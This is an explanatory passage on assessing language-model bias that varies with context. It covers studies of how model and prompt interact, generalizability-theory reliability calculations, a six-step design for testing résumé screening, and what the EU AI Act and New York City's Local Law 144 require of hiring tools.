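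Trhlik and colleagues come closer to answering this question in their experiment with nine models. They split the variation in average emotion and personality scores into three parts. On average, 40 percent came from differences between models, 40 percent from differences between contexts, and 20 percent from the interaction, meaning the extent to which differences between models changed with the context. The interaction's share was 41 percent for anger and 9 percent for surprise. These figures do not test the interaction, because each combination of model and context contributes only one average. Any random error in those averages counts as interaction, so the true share is probably lower. The scores also typically differed from those of a reference text by only 0.3 percentage points, so even a large share of the variation would be hard to notice in practice.

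Some analyses leave the interaction out altogether. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) studied 13 models with eight families of system prompts at three levels of clarity, which gave 312 observations. Its statistical model has the form

outcome = model + prompt family + clarity.

The analysis has no interaction between model and prompt family, so it assumes that a prompt family shifts every model by the same amount, and any departure from that ends up in the error term. The data would have allowed a test of this assumption, because the three main effects leave 290 degrees of freedom and the interaction would use only 84.

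*PowerBench* (2026) uses a more flexible method. It measures whether 24 models refuse a request more often when only the nationality, the requester's identity or the language changes. The analysis treats the models as a sample from a larger population and allows the effect of context to differ for each model (a random slope). The error bar on the average effect then accounts for differences between models, so a strong reaction in a few of them is less likely to be mistaken for a general pattern. This approach needs many models, and the five in the culture experiment would be too few to estimate how much such effects vary.

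*PowerBench* summarizes the change in refusals as (b - c)/(b + c), where b is the number of prompts that switch to refusal and c is the number that switch away from it. If 30 prompts switch to refusal and 10 switch away, the score is 20/40 = 0.5. The measure ignores prompts that don't switch, so it gives the direction of a bias but not how common it is. A model with 3 switches to refusal and 1 away would also score 0.5.

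### Are some effects the same in every model?

Several context effects have the same direction in every model tested, including the year effect and the vlog effect. Gao and Kreiss (2025) found another in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*. They gave six open models prompts about people with a physical feature, such as a moustache or long hair, and looked at which pronoun each model predicted next. Some prompts mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, as bias tests often do, and others did neither.

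Prompts that resembled a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely across the models. On average, switching between versions of a prompt moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another. Llama 3.1 8B changed much less than the rest. The shared direction of the shift suggests that bias tests in general may make models look more gender-neutral than they are in ordinary use. Even so, the models could rank differently on a test than in ordinary use, because the test would most overstate the neutrality of the models that are more sensitive to the prompt.

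Context may have little effect on any model's business advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, gave ChatGPT, Claude and other models seven common business dilemmas. Regardless of the company's circumstances, the models mostly favored standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, using AI to support staff over using it to replace them, and the long term over the short term.

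This is good evidence that the models share a leaning, but weaker evidence that context affects them all equally. If every model recommends the long-term option almost every time, a choice between two options can reveal little difference between them. The result still contrasts with the culture experiment, where a few sentences about a company changed the ratings considerably. Choosing a strategy for a company may depend less on how the company is described than rating a statement as an employee does.

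Only one of these studies reports a direct test that found no difference between models in the effects of context. *When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (2026) analyzed 14,306 recommendations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro about ethical decisions in organizations. Scarce resources made the models 12.0 percentage points more likely to endorse an action, and severe consequences made them 11.3 points less likely. None of the interactions between these features and the model was significant.

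The paper reports substantial agreement between human raters (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71) on responses that had only one rater each. Measuring agreement requires at least two people to rate the same response, so the figure can't be right as described, which casts some doubt on this result and the rest of the analysis.

Even a reliable nonsignificant result would not show that the effects were equal. If half of the roughly 4,770 responses per model described scarce resources, the difference between two models' effects would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The study could easily have missed a difference of 3 points, but probably not one of 10. To show that an effect is practically the same in every model, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the plausible range for the true difference lies entirely below that size.

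## How should bias be assessed when it depends on context?

A bias score from one task may not hold in another, so a company choosing a model should start with how it plans to use the model. Suppose an employer is choosing between two models to screen résumés for three kinds of job, with a description of the company's culture in the prompt. It could plan its test in six steps.

1. Name the decision and the harm. Results can reverse between two decisions about the same people, as when the older models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested were more willing to hire women but mostly offered them less pay. The method of selection matters too. Tan and colleagues tested both head-to-head choices and separate scoring followed by a shortlist. Equal treatment means a 50 percent win rate in head-to-head choices, but in separate scoring it means that every version of a résumé ties for the top score.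 In our example the decision is whether to interview, and the harm is rejecting someone because of race or gender.

2. List the contexts in which the model will work. The employer knows its three kinds of job and can collect the prompts its recruiters actually write. A developer who can't predict how customers will use a model has to guess. Trhlik and colleagues picked writing tasks that differed in formality, audience and point of view, expecting most other tasks to fall somewhere between them.

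3. Write several versions of each context. Three people could each describe the company's culture without seeing the others' text.

4. Add neutral and placebo prompts. Here the neutral prompt would contain only the job, the résumé and the question. The placebo would add equally long irrelevant text, since irrelevant details alone can change a model's answers.

5. Give every prompt to both models with the same résumés. Three jobs, three kinds of prompt (neutral, placebo and culture), three versions of each, 100 résumés, two names and two models make 10,800 decisions.

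6. Choose the main comparisons, and the largest acceptable gap, before looking at any results. Basu and Chakraborty limited themselves to six main tests per model and treated everything else as exploratory.

The employer also has to decide how often to repeat each prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* suggests setting a precision target in advance, such as a 95 percent confidence interval of ±0.2 on a five-point scale. This takes about 24 runs if the standard deviation of a model's answers is 0.5, and about 96 if it is 1. But repetition only makes the average for one exact prompt more precise.

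### More contexts or more runs?

A branch of statistics called generalizability theory helps to divide a limited number of runs between contexts and repetitions. It splits the variation in scores into components, each measured as a variance (the square of a standard deviation). In this invented example, models' true averages across contexts differ with a variance of 0.10. The interaction between model and context has a variance of 0.30, and repeated runs of the same prompt have a variance of 0.20. If every model answers in c contexts, with r runs in each, the reliability of the models' averages is

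0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30/c + 0.20/(c × r)).

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured averages that comes from real differences between models. The table shows the reliability that 100 runs per model can achieve, with one much larger test for comparison.

| Contexts | Runs in each | Total runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
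| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.95 |

With one context, the interaction adds its full 0.30 to the error, no matter how many runs there are. Spreading the same 100 runs over ten contexts cuts this to 0.03. If the variation follows a bell curve, a test with a reliability of 0.25 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. With a reliability of 0.76, this rises to about 84 percent. By this formula, one run in each of 100 contexts is best, but somebody has to write the contexts, and the interaction can't be separated from random variation with only one run per context.

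#### Which contexts do the results apply to?

The formula assumes that the tested contexts are a random sample of the contexts of interest. Ten writing tasks would therefore not give a reliability of 0.76 for résumé screening, and ten descriptions of the same clan culture would not give 0.76 for company cultures in general. If the type of culture contributes 0.20 of the interaction variance and the wording contributes 0.10, ten clan descriptions give a reliability of only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.002) = 0.32.

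Some features of a test are fixed rather than sampled. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats essay tasks and raters as samples from larger sets, but keeps two task types fixed because every form of the exam includes both. Similarly, the four culture types are a fixed set, and the texts describing each type are a sample of the many possible ones.

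A company that will use only one prompt doesn't need to generalize to other prompts. The way a model reacts to that prompt is part of what the company wants to measure, so the interaction counts as a real difference between models. The reliability of 100 runs is then (0.10 + 0.30) / (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.002), or more than 0.99, though the same runs are still poor evidence about prompts in general. NIST, the U.S. standards institute, similarly distinguishes accuracy on one benchmark from more general accuracy, and advises evaluators to state which they are estimating. Its report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), shows how to estimate the components of variance with mixed models.

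Comparing models also needs fewer contexts than measuring how biased they are. If a market prompt raises every model's score equally, their order stays the same, but their average scores depend on how many market prompts the test includes. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) therefore defines a relative reliability and an absolute reliability, which also counts this shared effect as error. If the shared effect has a variance of 0.40 in the example, the absolute reliability with ten contexts is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.002) = 0.58.

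#### Estimating the components

Nobody knows the components beforehand, so *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends estimating them with a small pilot study, then calculating how precise various larger designs would be. This is easier with language models than with human raters, because adding questions, prompt versions or repetitions only requires more model calls. The paper advises using the calculation as a guide rather than a mechanical rule, since its results depend on which prompts the pilot happened to include.

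The pilot must vary the right things. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, presents a formula like the one above to show whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both. But the components it reports come from a simpler analysis that treats each combination of model and prompt as a single unit. That analysis can show whether more runs would help, but not whether more models would, because it doesn't separate differences between models from differences between prompts.

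### Average, spread or worst case?

This invented table shows the gender gap, in percentage points, when two models screen the same résumés for four companies.

| | Clan | Adhocracy | Hierarchy | Market | Average | Spread (largest minus smallest) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Model A has the better average, while Model B has the smaller spread and the better worst case. Which of these matters depends on who is assessing the models.

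A buyer with one culture needs the result for that culture, so a clan company should prefer A and a market company should prefer B. A recruitment agency with many clients needs an average weighted by the share of its applicants who apply to each type of company. If 80 percent apply to market companies and the rest to the other types, the average gap is 4.2 points for A and 3 for B, which reverses the order in the table. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a model that favors women by 4 points in one company and men by 4 in another has an average gap of zero.

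The spread is most useful to a developer, who can see from A's results that competitive language is the problem to fix. It is a poor basis for choosing a model, because a model with a gap of 10 points in every company would also have a spread of zero.

A regulator has more reason to look at the worst case, since women who apply to market companies gain nothing from A's fairness elsewhere. However, the worst result in a set is usually partly due to chance. If the true gap is the same in ten contexts and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the largest estimate will average about 3 points above the true gap. The same problem affects Tan and colleagues' measure, the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight demographic groups. Even with no real differences between the groups, independent standard errors of 2 points would make that measure average almost 6 points.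 A tester should therefore rerun the worst context with fresh answers and report the second result.

Anyone publishing an average should also publish the list of contexts behind it, as Trhlik and colleagues recommend. Basu and Chakraborty advise against publishing separate rates for each country, because readers might take them as facts about the countries. That is sensible for a public benchmark on stereotypes, but a buyer choosing a model for one company needs the result for that kind of company.

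Basu and Chakraborty also suggest rough limits for how far a change of context may shift the share of stereotypes. They consider a shift of 2 to 5 percentage points worth monitoring, and one of 5 or more likely to need correction. These limits can't replace a judgment about the harm. If 10,000 women apply for jobs, even a 2-point gap in the interview rate means 200 fewer interviews for them.

### Should a model be insensitive to whatever varies?

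Basu and Chakraborty offer a rule for choosing a model: "if deployment varies on dimension d, require low sensitivity on d." They illustrate it with two hypothetical models. Model A's answers vary a lot with the country (0.12) and little with the observer (0.03). Model B's do the reverse (0.04 and 0.11). They recommend B for a global customer service chatbot and A for a platform with diverse users. But a global chatbot also has diverse users, so neither model meets the rule as stated.

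More seriously, the rule ignores how biased a model is to begin with. The next table uses real results from the full grid. The two middle columns are calculated from each model's average and its observer effect.

| Model | Average share of stereotypes | With a similar observer | With a dissimilar observer | Variation with observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 3.1 points |
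| Grok 4.1 | 78% | 72% | 84% | 11.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70% | 64% | 77% | 12.6 points |

The rule selects Claude Haiku for a product with diverse users. But DeepSeek chose fewer stereotypes than Claude Haiku with both kinds of observer, so a buyer who wants few stereotypes should prefer DeepSeek, even though its results vary more between observers. The choice between Claude Haiku and Grok is less clear, because Grok chose fewer stereotypes on average but more in its worst case. The figures come from only 50 items, but they are enough to show that a model whose results vary less can still be consistently more biased.

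In a small hiring experiment in the same study, models predicted which of three candidates most hiring managers would prefer, in settings that ranged from a San Francisco startup in 2024 to a New York finance firm in 1965. Claude and Gemini always chose the candidate with a Harvard MBA and four years at McKinsey. GPT-3.5 chose a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, in 20 percent of answers set in 2024 and 2 percent of those set in 1985. By the rule, Claude and Gemini did best, but giving the same answer for 1965 and 2024 does not prove that a model is fair.

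A model should sometimes react to its context, as Basu and Chakraborty accept. In another of their experiments, Gemini predicted whether a witness named James Mitchell would report a minor crime to the police in Minneapolis. It predicted that he would in 80 percent of answers set in 2019 and in none set in 2021. A police officer murdered George Floyd in that city in 2020, so it is reasonable to predict some fall in willingness to call the police, but not a fall to zero.

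The rule works when the factor being varied should make no difference. A candidate's race should not affect an interview decision, so any sensitivity to it is bias. A company's culture can matter, because a competitive company may reasonably want more ambitious people. The model may therefore accept different candidates under a market prompt, but the gap between equally qualified men and women should stay near zero.

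A better rule is to set a limit on harm, reject any model that exceeds it in a context that matters, and choose among the rest by their average in expected use, along with cost and quality. With a limit of 4 points on the gender gap, the recruitment agency would reject A because of its 5-point gap for market companies. With a limit of 6, both models would pass, and B would still have the better weighted average for the agency. Low sensitivity is still useful when nobody can predict the contexts, because a model that has changed little across contexts so far is less likely to surprise its users.

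### What if there are too many contexts to test?

One objection to testing for bias across contexts is that no one can test every combination of job, company, country and wording. Basu and Chakraborty's full grid took 54,000 answers per model for 50 items at three temperature settings. Their budgeted version uses a fifth of the contexts but many more items, so it needed about 313,000 answers per model, nearly six times as many. Running the full grid with all those items would take about 1.5 million answers per model. The budgeted version costs less than that, but a company with little to spend would also have to cut items.

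Reliability depends on the number of contexts tested, not the number that exist, just as an opinion poll needs no more people in a large country than in a small one. A tester can list the features that vary, draw 40 combinations at random and get a good estimate of the average. Random sampling is much worse at finding rare problems. If a problem appears in 1 percent of contexts, a random sample of 40 has a 67 percent chance of missing it entirely. The tester should also add contexts that seem likely to cause trouble, such as a prompt that stresses "cultural fit", and report them separately so that they don't distort the average.

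Monitoring after release can catch some of the bias that earlier tests missed. In a March 2026 report on deployed AI systems, NIST describes a growing need for such monitoring alongside testing before release. But an employer that monitors only its own interview decisions will be slow to detect bias. If it interviews half of all applicants, it needs about 1,600 male and 1,600 female applicants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point gap in interview rates. Even then, differences in the applicants' qualifications may explain the gap.

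A quicker method would be to run a fixed set of paired résumés, identical apart from the name, through the live system every month with whatever prompt the recruiters are using. The monthly test would also reveal changes in the model itself, which the provider may update without notice.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists recruitment and selection among them, including tools that match or rank applicants. An assistant that recommends suppliers would not fall into this category.

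The European Union's rules for high-risk hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Tools already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption does not mention prompts, so it is unclear whether a new system prompt could count as a significant design change.

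Most of the testing duties will fall on the provider, the company that develops the tool or sells it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a high-risk system before release, using measures and thresholds set beforehand, and ensure it performs "consistently" for its intended purpose. They must also consider the context in which customers will presumably use it, and later take account of monitoring data. Providers must also examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, according to the Commission's *Article 10* page. The data must reflect the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the intended purpose requires.

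The employer is a deployer, with lighter duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months and inform the people affected. The wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* also requires them to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. A description of company culture might count as input data, but this requirement does not oblige the employer to measure how the description changes decisions.

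The Act therefore does not explicitly require providers to test across contexts or to test the deployer's own prompt. The word "consistently" is the best argument for a duty to test across contexts. If a provider invites employers to paste in a description of their culture, it can hardly know that its tool performs consistently without trying several descriptions. Regulators and courts have not yet settled whether the article requires this.

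The 2026 regulation makes it easier for employers to test voluntarily. It recognizes that deployers' own actions can cause bias. It also allows deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. Tests that use invented names on paired résumés may not need such data.

### What does New York City require?

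New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, explains what the audit must contain. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects, or how highly it scores, people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by that of the most favored group to get the group's impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 50 percent of women, the impact ratio for men is 0.8. The law does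 not require an employer to act on a poor result, although laws against discrimination still apply.

The audit normally uses records of real applicants. If an employer supplies only its own records, they will reflect its own prompt, though the audit won't show whether the prompt caused any gap. But an auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed records or is using the tool for the first time. When there are too few records, the auditor can use test data instead. The department requires only an explanation of where that data came from.

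Pooling results across employers can hide bias that depends on context. Suppose two employers use the same model with different prompts, and each has 500 male and 500 female applicants. One prompt leads the model to select 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men, and the other does the reverse. Each employer alone has an impact ratio of 0.67 for the less favored sex. Together they select half of the women and half of the men, so the pooled impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity.

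Like the EU Act, the New York law does not require tests across contexts, and an audit can satisfy it without using the employer's own prompt. The department's guidance does not cover prompts that change between audits, so an employer could apparently rewrite its prompt the day after an audit and rely on the old result for the rest of the year.
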